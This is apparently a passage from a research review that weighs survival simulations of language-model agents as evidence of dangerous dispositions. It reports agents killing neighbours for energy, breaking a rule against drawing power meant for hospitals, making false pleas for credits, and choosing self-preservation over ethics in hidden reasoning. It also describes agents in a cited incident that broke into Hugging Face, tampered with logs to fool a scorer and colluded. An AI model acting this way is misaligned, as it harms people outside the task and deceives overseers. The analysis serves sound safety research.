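In the trials where GPT-4o attacked most often, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still cost 1 unit per turn and moving cost 2. The instructions listed "attack and kill" as a way to get energy, and the form that agents filled in every turn had an optional line for attacking. The instructions did not include staying alive or any other goal.

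Masumori and Ikegami don't report the number of trials, but every percentage they give is a multiple of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's gifts also fit this number. It made an average of 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches two gifts in one trial and none in the other five. The table converts the percentages to counts, assuming six trials. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a lone agent had to cross lethal poison to fetch treasure.

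| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with a gift, standard prompt | Trials in which the agent obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
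| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under the standard prompt, three models attacked in 11 of their 18 trials and the other five attacked in none of their 30. Chance is unlikely to produce that split, so the models very probably do differ in this setting. Each model's own attack rate is much less certain. A model that attacks in 39 percent of trials on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of not attacking in six trials, so six trials without an attack are only weak evidence that a particular model rarely or never attacks.

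The rates also depend on the length of a trial. Two agents that stood still would have about 20 turns each, or 40 chances to attack between them. If each agent attacked with probability 0.044 on every turn, the share of trials with at least one attack would be

1 − 0.956^40 ≈ 0.83

An 83 percent attack rate per trial could reflect a fairly small chance of attacking on each turn. It isn't comparable to the attack rates in Moroni and colleagues' study, which are measured per opportunity to attack.

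If a kill transfers the victim's whole store, it also leaves the pair's total lifetime unchanged. Two agents that stand still live for 20 turns each, or 40 turns in total. If one kills the other at once, it has 40 units and lives for 40 turns alone. In the bargaining model, fighting then causes no combined loss, so there is only one deal that both sides would accept instead of fighting. Attacks in these trials are therefore poor evidence about settings where fighting destroys something.

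The agents may not have known that their position was hopeless. Masumori and Ikegami say they kept the main instructions the same across experiments, and those instructions mention energy sources on the grid. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. One agent that did attack wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it, which should be impossible if every attack kills. Either some attacks failed or the model misread its situation. In both cases, the count of attacks may include some that the agent saw as self-defence.

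### One added sentence

Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent. Because it attacked less when told that the situation was a game, they suggest that its aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts rather than strategic game-playing.

Attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. If the sentence made no difference, the probability of a gap at least that large would be about 0.08 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. That is suggestive, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

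Results from the other models don't settle the matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials under both prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published table shows attacks in half the standard trials and none of the game trials, but one sentence in the text gives the reverse. The table is probably right, because it matches an earlier statement in the same passage that the Gemini models attacked in half the standard trials. If so, the three models that ever attacked did so in 11 of 18 standard trials and 4 of 18 game trials, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the sentence is right, the totals become 8 and 7, which are too close to show an effect.

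Even if the effect is real, it fits the opposing view at least as well. The added sentence did not change the food, the energy or the consequences of an attack, so a model whose behaviour changes that much is responding to cues in the text. The word "game" might suggest fair play, an audience or a test. The standard prompt hardly resembled real life either, since it had numbered agents on a grid with coordinates.

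In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or simply "attack" and found comparable behaviour, though they give no figures. This makes it less likely that the word "kill" caused the attacks. But agents still saw the attack option on the form every turn, and they might attack less often if they had to think of it themselves.

### The dispute over "survival instinct"

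Critics sometimes understate the case for the phrase "survival instinct". No one told these agents to want to live, yet the attackers cited survival to justify their attacks. One wrote that taking its neighbour's energy "may be the only way to survive", then apologised to the neighbour before attacking. If Masumori and Ikegami are right that models pick up such reasoning from human writing, a model can bring its own goal to a task whose designers gave it none, which would matter whatever one calls it.

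Critics can reply that the text implied the goal. It described energy, death and a way to get energy by killing, so a model that continues text plausibly will portray an agent trying to survive.

Masumori and Ikegami's results give some reason to doubt that a single drive explains both the attacks and the refusals to cross poison. If it did, the models that attacked most should also have refused most, but across the eight models the correlation between the two is almost exactly zero (calculated from the published percentages). Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave its energy away, but refused to cross in four trials out of six.

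Refusing to cross is also an ambiguous sign of self-preservation, because an agent that cared only about the treasure might have refused too. The instructions said that stepping on poison would soon be fatal, and a dead agent cannot collect treasure. In the tests with larger models, agents that obeyed advanced 6.7 steps on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on a safe path, which suggests that they died on the way.

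The larger problem is that Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed a survival instinct in some form, although some protected themselves, some favoured reproduction and some gave energy to others. A survival instinct that explains killing a neighbour and feeding it equally well cannot predict which one an agent will do. The narrower claim, that some models kill to prolong their own existence when the prompt offers the chance, is easier to test and has better support.

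*The Energy Society (2026)* uses the vocabulary of survival more cautiously. It describes a simulation in which language-model agents spend energy on every piece of text they generate, earn it back through jobs or donations, and shut down at zero. The paper explicitly uses "survival" as an analogy for agents that run out of budget and stop operating. Larger models consistently spent more energy than they earned, even without the extra charge for size, which is not what one would expect if they were better at keeping themselves going.

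### How far instructions can move the same model

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a language model playing a robot servant in an isolated town. GPT-4o controlled the town's other two characters, who were described as human. Each of the three began with 15 units of food, and no more would arrive. The prompt went much further than Masumori and Ikegami's, making avoiding death the top priority and pointing out that, morality aside, one could rob or steal.

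The researchers recorded no killings under any prompt. In the main experiment, with three runs per model, a language model searched the logs for wrongdoing. It found none by GPT-4o and an average of 4.33 violations per run by DeepSeek-R1, mostly spying. The category was broad and included, for example, a robot watching its owner and looking for chances to get extra food from him.

The robots were also bad at surviving. They lasted between 1.3 and 3.3 days on average and died with more than half their food uneaten. An agent that starves with food left, after being told that avoiding death is its top priority, is not a good subject for measuring a survival instinct. Chen and colleagues later had the program feed starving agents automatically. Under that rule, none of the four models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1, committed a violation with the ordinary prompt.

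In the same protected town, a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to override a model's safeguards, raised the counts from zero to between 181 and 244, with GPT-4o the highest. In another test, the robot had no food while its owner had 10 units and the third character had 100. DeepSeek-R1 planned 36 violations, including 17 thefts, across ten daily plans. A prompt that stressed ethics brought the number to zero.

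A model can go from no violations to hundreds depending on its instructions, a far larger gap than any between models under the ordinary prompt. Because the jailbreak pushes models toward bad behaviour, this doesn't rule out that models differ in disposition under neutral instructions, but it does mean that an operator's prompt can easily outweigh those differences.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the situation. Four copies of one model had to last 13 turns on a power supply that fell by 1 unit per turn. They could draw from a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid. The grid gave 10 units but, according to the prompt, took power from hospitals and homes. Agents could give each other power but could not attack, so the harm fell on people outside the game. The researchers ran each of eleven models ten times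 at each of three supply levels.

The choice of model mattered a great deal, with statistically significant differences in behaviour in about 84 percent of comparisons between two models at the same level of supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, while some models did so dozens of times per run. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce.

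The figure for plentiful power is more revealing because each agent in that condition began with enough to last the whole game, so it broke the rule without needing to. Scarcity made the agents' behavior worse, as it did for the learning agents in Gathering, but Qwen's agents were already taking power they had no use for. That reflects something other than an instinct to survive, perhaps a habit of using whatever yields the most power.

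When Mohammadi and Yavari added moral and emotional directives to the prompt, Qwen's count fell from 19.7 to 1.8 under plentiful power, but only from 31.3 to 20.8 under scarcity. The directives were far less effective on agents that needed the power. Testing the agent or the situation alone would have missed this interaction between them.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent comparison of models in a shared world, a simulated town built by the enterprise AI startup Emergence AI (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, *Fortune*). Ten agents lived there for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, publishing and paying each other. In four versions of the town, all ten agents ran on the same model, and in the fifth they ran on a mixture. The roles, rules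 and starting resources were the same in all five.

Crime totals in the press came from the company's web account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. A crime was a successful punch, theft or arson.

| World | Crimes, according to the company's web account | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, within about four days |
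| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |

The mixed world's total is uncertain. Akkil and colleagues give 237, but a language-model classifier that also counted attempts and agents' remarks about crimes found 600 violations. They plot the other worlds' totals without printing the numbers. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, such as a per-agent table that lists 28 arsons by an agent named Flora and an account of Flora's campaign that gives 56. These problems don't undermine the contrast between Claude's zero and Gemini's hundreds, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact figures.

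Agents in this world die when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them, so the agents in Grok's world, which Angelo reports ended with 183 crimes and extinction, could not have killed one another directly. In the mixed world, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Everyone in the GPT-5-mini world died after only two crimes because, according to Emergence AI, the agents failed to do what survival required. In the Gemini world, 683 crimes killed nobody. Crime may still have hastened some deaths indirectly, since agents buy energy with credits, start with only three, and can lose up to ten in one theft. Akkil and colleagues do not break the deaths down by cause, so the role of crime in Grok's collapse is unknown.

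The prompt also encouraged the behaviour it prohibited. Every agent had an "influence" need that it could replenish by asserting dominance, and the list of ways to do so included punching and intimidation, followed by a reminder that violence was criminal. The instructions called for a "bias toward action". The agent called the conflict mediator was instructed to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations. The five founding articles of the town's constitution, as printed in the paper, do not forbid violence, theft or arson, so the bans appeared mainly in short notes elsewhere in the prompt and in the tool descriptions.

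Every world shared this prompt, so it cannot explain why the worlds differed. But because of the prompt, the comparison measures how readily each model accepts an invitation to violence that comes with a warning, not how often it would become violent without an invitation.

### Why a world's crime total is not a model's disposition

Ten agents that react to each other count as one observation rather than ten. In the Grok world, an agent named Blackbox punched another named Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. An hour later Flora stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Chains of reactions like these can turn small differences between models into large ones.

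Suppose each violent act provokes m further acts on average. One unprovoked act then leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each violent act provokes 0.5 further acts on average, one initial attack leads to 2 acts in total, including itself. If the average is 0.95, the total is 20. Two worlds with ten initial attacks each could therefore end with 20 and 200 violent acts (these numbers are invented). A strong tendency to retaliate is also a dangerous disposition, but it differs from a tendency to attack first, and the crime totals combine the two.

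The mixed world offers some evidence about the effect of neighbours. In a world of only Grok agents, those agents committed violations in 4.6 percent of their actions, compared with 0.4 percent in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to the restraining norms of a low-violation majority, but when they discuss the Claude agents, they describe the same world as having a high-violation majority. Retaliation would explain the drop without any norms, since an agent that is rarely hit has less to avenge. The roles also differed, because Grok filled all ten in its own world and only three in the mixed one.

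Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, committed three violations, and the other committed none. Flora had burned Kade's home and the town library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Emergence AI presents the change as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But these were only three acts in 4,122, all against the agent that had burned Kade's home, so reprisal seems a simpler description than a learned norm.

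Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates follow the underlying model and not the role, but the mixed world has a clear exception. Of its three agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Flora and Mira committed 216 violations between them, while Anchor, the conflict mediator, committed 3. Anchor took fewer actions, but its violation rate was still 0.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for Flora. The same model in the same world behaved very differently depending on its role, its personality or what happened to it.

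Claude's world had no crime, but it did have conflict over resources. Agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, although records showed they had credits to spare. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the Claude world, compared with 7 in the mixed world, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. A plea repeated to five neighbours counted as five claims, so there were far fewer separate episodes. A study that recorded only punches, thefts and fires would have found no conflict in this world.

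The researchers acknowledge that their published numbers come from one representative run per world, although the company ran each setup several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent. They also acknowledge that the models were mostly cheaper versions, not each developer's best. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and the company says it is not making causal claims about them. However, the company does use the results to argue that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. An independent rerun would be useful, and the company has released its prompts and logs, which should help.

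### Whether the same models stand out elsewhere

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 written scenarios instead of in a grid simulation. In each scenario, an AI system with a job in, for instance, medicine or finance faces a threat to its existence, such as a more efficient competitor. The model chooses between an ethical option that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that preserves it. It answers twice, once in a "superficial" thought that users will see and once in an "inner" thought hidden from them.

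Four of the models also appeared in Masumori and Ikegami's trials.

| Model | Grid trials with an attack, standard prompt | Harmful choice in the visible answer | Harmful choice in the hidden answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 4.0% | 62.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 28.1% | 40.3% | 0.0% |

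The two models that attacked in the grid also chose harm in the scenarios more often than the other two, judging by the visible answers. With four models, this match would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4.1 never attacked in the grid, but it is the worst of the four when judged by the hidden answers.

It is unclear whether a model's visible or hidden answers better reflect what it would do. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden answer as the thought that guides action. But the prompt asked for both a public and a private answer, which suggests that the two should differ. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9 percent of its visible answers and 92.7 percent of its hidden ones. The gap might reflect a concealed motive, or the model might have been writing the character that the format called for.

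Lu and colleagues also studied the models' internal activity, using a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, in this case self-preservation. Harmful choices correlated with the trait, and adjusting the vector changed how often the models made them. This is better evidence of an internal cause than any count of choices, and it shows that these models represent self-preservation and can act on it. It doesn't show that the trait is strong in ordinary use, since researchers can find directions for many traits that a model rarely displays.

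GPT-4o's behavior is the hardest to explain by disposition. It was the most aggressive model in Masumori and Ikegami's grid, but it committed no violations in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, where the prompt put avoiding death first and mentioned robbery. Claude models fit the disposition view best. Different versions never attacked in the grid, almost never tapped the forbidden power supply, committed no crimes in their own town, and rarely or never chose harm in Lu and colleagues' scenarios. Four research groups chose these settings independently, so the wording of any one prompt cannot explain the pattern. These results show a tendency to refrain from violence across settings, but there is much less evidence that any model's readiness to fight carries over in the same way. The false pleas for credits also show that refraining from violence does not guarantee honesty.

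### Experiments that would tell them apart

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the two-agent trials on newer models. Masumori and Ikegami used versions from between late 2024 and mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. A rerun would be cheap and could also fix the main weaknesses of the original trials. Researchers would need nearly 60 trials under each prompt, instead of six, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50 to 25 percent.

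To check whether the game sentence matters because it mentions a game, researchers could try a dozen other sentences that leave the stakes unchanged, some about games and others about the weather or the size of the grid. If GPT-4o's attack rate changed only with the sentences about games, the idea of a game would be having a specific effect. If the rate changed with many of the sentences, whatever their topic, the 83.3 percent would be little evidence of a stable tendency.

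Researchers could test whether agents fight to survive by changing what happens when an agent runs out of energy. The agent could die in one version, pause and return later with its memory intact in another, and lose points in a third. If agents fight to stay in existence, they should attack most often in the first version. If the attack rates were equal, the agents would be pursuing energy because the prompt made it important.

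Researchers should also remove the attack option from the action form and give agents general tools that make an attack possible without mentioning it. In the town simulations, they could place a single copy of each model among neighbours that follow fixed scripts, some that never strike first and some that do. The number of attacks on peaceful neighbours would measure a readiness to start fights, and the number on hostile ones would measure retaliation. Scripted neighbours would also make each run a separate observation, which a town of ten interacting agents cannot provide.

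## Whether simulated fighting works as an early warning

Suppose better experiments found a model that attacks peaceful neighbours however its prompt is worded. Its developer would still have to decide how much more to worry about releasing it, which depends on how often harmless models do the same. The attacks are a useful warning if dangerous models are more likely than harmless ones to make them.

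### How much a fight should change an estimate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems would harm rivals to get resources once deployed (all the numbers in this example are invented). A team runs each system in a survival simulation, and 90 of the 100 dangerous systems fight, but so do 720 (80 percent) of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 810 fighters, or 11 percent, are dangerous. Before the test, the team estimated a 10 percent chance that any one system was dangerous, so seeing a system fight barely changes that estimate.

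If only 20 percent of the safe systems fight, there are 180 safe fighters instead of 720. Then 90 of the 270 fighters are dangerous, and the estimate rises to 33 percent. In general, if d is the share of systems that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous systems that fight and f the share of safe systems that fight, the chance that a fighter is dangerous is

d × h / (d × h + (1 − d) × f)

Other agents killed nearly every trained fighter in the 2021 version of Neural MMO. Fighting in a game like that is a weak warning sign, because almost any agent trained in it would fight. It is more informative when a system does not fight. In the first version of the example, 190 systems do not fight and 10 of them are dangerous, so learning that a system does not fight lowers the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 10 to about 5 percent.

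Repeating the same game measures more precisely how often one system attacks in it, but doesn't show how often safe systems attack. A different game can add more. If it had the same 90 and 20 percent rates and its errors were unrelated to the first game's, a system that fought in both would have a 69 percent chance of being dangerous. But two grid worlds that both list killing as a way to get energy would probably give false alarms for the same safe systems, so the second would add little.

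Real values for h and f are hard to find. Three of the eight models in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials attacked at least once under the standard prompt. If all eight are safe in ordinary use, f is about 38 percent, and an attack in a game that flagged even 90 percent of dangerous systems would raise the estimated chance that a system is dangerous only from 10 percent to 21 percent. Eight models are too few to rely on, and nobody has shown that all eight are safe in ordinary use.

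Researchers have no set of systems known to be dangerous from which to estimate h. As a substitute, they could train a copy of a model to harm rivals whenever doing so benefits it, using tasks unlike the game. They could then check whether the copy behaves differently from the original in the game. This would show whether the game can detect one kind of danger, though a real danger might take another form.

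### Why such worlds may still be worth running

Survival simulations are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat the same situation with one thing changed, which is impossible in a real conflict. They can also show that a behaviour is possible. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents working with real tools, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out that a single counterexample can show a system is vulnerable, whereas showing it is robust takes extensive evidence. They call their study an "early-warning analysis" and do not try to estimate failure rates. A fight in a survival simulation can likewise serve as a counterexample, but it takes place on a grid rather than in the kind of setting where people use the system.

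The simulations also suggest that agents are more dangerous when they are close to running out of a resource, when one strike can remove a rival, and when nothing enforces a promise. An operator can look for these conditions in a real system without knowing how often they lead to an attack. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives a similar example, in which planners simulate the crowd at a large event to find weak points in the evacuation plan. The simulation is useful to them even if they cannot say how likely an emergency is.

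A weak warning can be enough to justify a response that takes little effort, such as keeping more detailed logs. But a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If a developer would delay a release only when the chance of danger exceeds 25 percent, the second game in the example can cause a delay, but the first can't, because even its worst result puts that chance at 11 percent.

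### What a simulation leaves out

Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that make simulations practical but limit what they show about deployment. All five occur in survival simulations.

| Simplification | What testers may miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one agent by itself | Failures that arise when agents interact | Masumori and Ikegami's lone agent crossing poison |
| Limiting actions and tools | Whether the agent can decide when and how to use a larger set | Movement and attacks only in the 2019 Neural MMO |
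| Using game-like scenarios | The complexity of real coordination, and choices that change with the setting | GPT-4o attacking in a grid but committing no violations in Chen and colleagues' main experiment |
| Running for a short time | Behaviour that appears once agents adapt to each other | Two agents with about 20 turns each to live |
| Tidying up what agents observe | Mistakes in handling messy information | A clean description of the grid, with coordinates |

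Adding detail is not a simple fix for these problems. Reid and colleagues explain that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to match to any particular one. Emergence World, the simulated town with more than 120 tools, is far more detailed than a food grid, but there is no real deployment to calibrate its settings against.

They also advise testing agents exactly as their owners will deploy them, because changing the prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Survival simulations almost never follow this advice, since they give the model a prompt about energy and death that no ordinary user would write.

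Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a system attacks in one run out of 1,000, a team that runs the simulation 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no attack. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as a broken communication channel or a malfunctioning agent. This makes rare failures easier to find, but the failure rate under those conditions doesn't predict the rate in normal use.

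More broadly, Reid and colleagues advise testing in four stages: simple simulations, an isolated environment with realistic constraints, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. They recommend investigating any results that differ between stages before going further. Survival simulations belong in the first stage, which they expect to provide only initial clues. A pilot can also mislead, because close human oversight may hide problems that appear when there is less of it.

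### Multiplying the simulated rate

For simulations of a specific real system, Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor. If the system fails at rate p in simulation, testers estimate its rate in deployment as

p × n

where n is larger the less they trust the simulation. A survival game that models no particular system falls outside this advice, but its results are exactly the kind that people want to correct, so it is worth seeing what the formula does to them.

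If a model never attacks in 50 runs, its observed attack rate is zero, and multiplying that rate by any factor still gives an estimate of zero. But a model that attacks in 5.8 percent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of never attacking in 50 runs. A more cautious tester could multiply 5.8 percent by the factor instead, and a factor of 5 would then give an estimate of 29 percent.

If a model attacks in 30 percent of runs, multiplying that rate by five gives an estimate of 150 percent. This is possible if the estimate is a number of incidents per month, but not if it is a probability. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the estimate below 100 percent. A 30 percent chance is odds of 3 to 7, and five times that is 15 to 7, or about 68 percent. With either method, a model that never attacks in the simulation gets an estimate of zero.

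The formula also assumes that simulations understate the danger, but a survival simulation could easily overstate it. In the invented grid world, trade cut attacks from 12 to 2 in every 100 meetings. Multiplying the 12 by 5 would give a forecast of 60, thirty times too high for agents that can trade.

Pilots could provide some evidence about n. If a system fails in 2 percent of simulated runs and in 3 of 50 pilot runs, the observed factor is 3, which testers could use for the next similar system. But 3 failures in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 17 percent, so the factor could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8. These figures are also invented, but a small pilot would leave a similar amount of uncertainty.

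### How often researchers check simulations against reality

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. Subjective judgement, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, was the main method of validation in 22 of them and the only method in 15. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the output of language models, which Larooij and Törnberg consider circular. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted a few differently.

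The review concerns simulated people, and not all of its criticisms apply to simulations of AI agents, but the one about data leakage does. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge in a simulation may already have been in the training data. Sugarscape is decades old, and stories about starving rivals are much older, so a model that kills for food in a grid might be reproducing behavior described in its training data.

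Researchers could test whether a model attacks to gain energy or to follow a familiar plot, for example by simulating a world where an attack uses more energy than it yields. A model attacking for energy would stop once it understood the rule, while a model following the plot might continue.

Taillandier and colleagues, who analysed 74 recent studies, warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has validated their behaviour. Survival simulations are particularly prone to this because the program tracks food and health exactly and the results are precise percentages. That precision is not evidence of whether the model would make the same choices elsewhere.

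Taillandier and colleagues also propose, but have not tried, a check for whether interaction between agents matters. Researchers would replace the language-model agents with simple ones that make each choice as often as the originals did but do not respond to each other. If the overall pattern stays the same, the agents' reactions to each other probably did not cause it. In Emergence World, this could show how much of a town's crime total came from retaliation.

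Making agents more lifelike may not help either. In *Too human to model* (2026), Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell argue that language-model agents can be too detailed for a model meant to isolate a cause. They imagine using such agents to rebuild a standard model of how new products spread, in which one step often stands for a year. A single conversation would then have to represent a year of changing opinions, and the researchers would have to keep steering it toward the product, until they were staging the decisions they meant to study.

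Survival simulations face the same trade-off. The fighting in Gathering has a clear explanation, but its agents are tiny networks that can only play that game. Emergence World uses models that people also use for real work, but its agents have so many roles, tools and grudges that it is hard to tell what caused any particular crime.

Even good validation could not settle every case. Luo and colleagues argue that validation separates a principled tool from a "Magic 8 Ball", but they note that nobody can observe what would have happened under a decision nobody made. This limit applies particularly to warnings. If a developer retrains a model because it attacked in a simulation, nobody will find out whether the original model would have attacked anyone in use.

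Luo and colleagues also say that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. Emergence AI both built and ran Emergence World, which is another reason to want an independent rerun.

### When models act on what they believe about the test

A model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, in which case the simulation would miss real danger. It might also attack because it takes the situation to be a game in which attacking is harmless, which would raise a false alarm.

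Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 systems, half of the dangerous systems recognise the simulation and hold back, so that only 45 of the 100 fight, while safe systems still fight 20 percent of the time. A system that fights then has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of 33 percent. Not fighting loses even more of its value as reassurance, because the share of dangerous systems among those that do not fight rises from 1.4 to 7 percent.

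Suppose instead that half of the safe systems attack because they recognise a game, while the other half still attack 20 percent of the time. Then 60 percent of safe systems fight, and seeing a fight raises the estimate only to 14 percent.

In the survival simulations, GPT-4o attacked less when one added sentence described the situation as a game. This is the simulations' closest evidence on whether models behave differently when they believe their safety is being tested, but it comes from very few trials, and a model that thinks it is in a game doesn't necessarily think its safety is being tested.

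A real incident provides better evidence that models act on beliefs about how they are being evaluated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

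According to METR, the agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent altered some part of them, always on a small scale. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

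These agents broke rules because of what they believed about the test, which shows that a model's beliefs about an evaluation can affect its behaviour, even when those beliefs are false. It doesn't show that models behave better when they think they are being tested. A grid world with numbered agents and coordinates is especially easy to recognise as a test.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested would help only a little. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. It would be better to present the same conflict twice, once as a grid game and once as ordinary work, and compare how often the model harms its rival.

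### What agents have done with real tools

Shapira and colleagues gave six AI agents their own email accounts, storage and access to a chat server, and let them run commands on their own machines. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The researchers often got the agents to do harm, mostly because the agents were too willing to help. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 email records after he claimed to be in a hurry. The same agent agreed to keep another researcher's secret. When she pressed it to delete the email containing the secret, it wiped its own email set-up, but the email remained in the online mailbox. A different agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but sent the full text of an email containing it.

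Agents also wasted resources without any rivalry. When a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other, they continued for about an hour and started designing a system for working together. Agents also set up background processes with no end point, which would keep using their owners' computing resources. In a survival simulation, an hour of conversation and a joint project between two agents would look like a success.

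The closest thing to hostility between agents came after the agent that wiped its email posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent accused it of stealing credentials and put it on an "arrests" list.

These agents also rarely acted on their own initiative and tended to ask their owners for instructions, even when told to act independently. An agent in a grid world has no owner to ask and must choose an action every turn, so it may attack in situations where a deployed agent would stop and wait.

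This study shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the set-up went against the software's security advice not to share one agent among several people.

The Hugging Face incident was much more serious, and it also depended on cooperation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR reports that many agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents near the end of their runs being recruited for experiments likely to end them, including one that reasoned "Sacrifice rational."

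One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". It was an attack on a real company, so it showed directly that such systems can do harm outside a game, whereas a simulated fight leaves that to be inferred. The incident also exposed a weakness in staged testing, which assumes that early failures stay contained. This failure began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated.

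Neither study provides a clear case of deployed AI agents harming one another over scarce resources. METR reports that agents' efforts to manage shared infrastructure sometimes broke down into conflicts, but this happened in an evaluation, not in ordinary use. Such cases may still exist, since two studies could miss them and owners may not notice or publish them. Still, these studies do not provide the most direct check on what survival simulations suggest.

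### Whether any simulation anticipated this

Among survival simulations, Mohammadi and Yavari's comes closest. Its agents could tap a forbidden power supply at the expense of hospitals and homes. They could help each other, and the harm fell on people outside the game, as it did at Hugging Face. But each agent decided for itself whether to tap the supply, and the researchers did not study whether agents would organise to break the rule together.

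Some agents in Masumori and Ikegami's grid also gave energy away when they were close to death. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in most of its trials, which resembles the self-sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident more than GPT-4o's attacks do. The resemblance is loose because the models were different and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so an agent that expected to fail anyway had little to lose by helping the others.

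The incident is consistent with the view that scarcity leads to fighting, because the agents were not competing for the same thing. One agent could pass without making another fail, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Under bargaining theory, too, they had little reason to fight. The survival simulations gave no warning that agents with no reason to fight each other may have a reason to join forces against someone else.

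Researchers could build this possibility into a survival simulation by adding an outsider who holds a large store of food and takes no part in the game. Two agents would have to work together to open the store, and the outsider would starve if they did. The researchers could vary whether the agents compete for food or share it, and count harm to the outsider separately from attacks between agents. If agents that shared food robbed the outsider more often, counting only attacks between agents would make the most harmful runs look the most peaceful.
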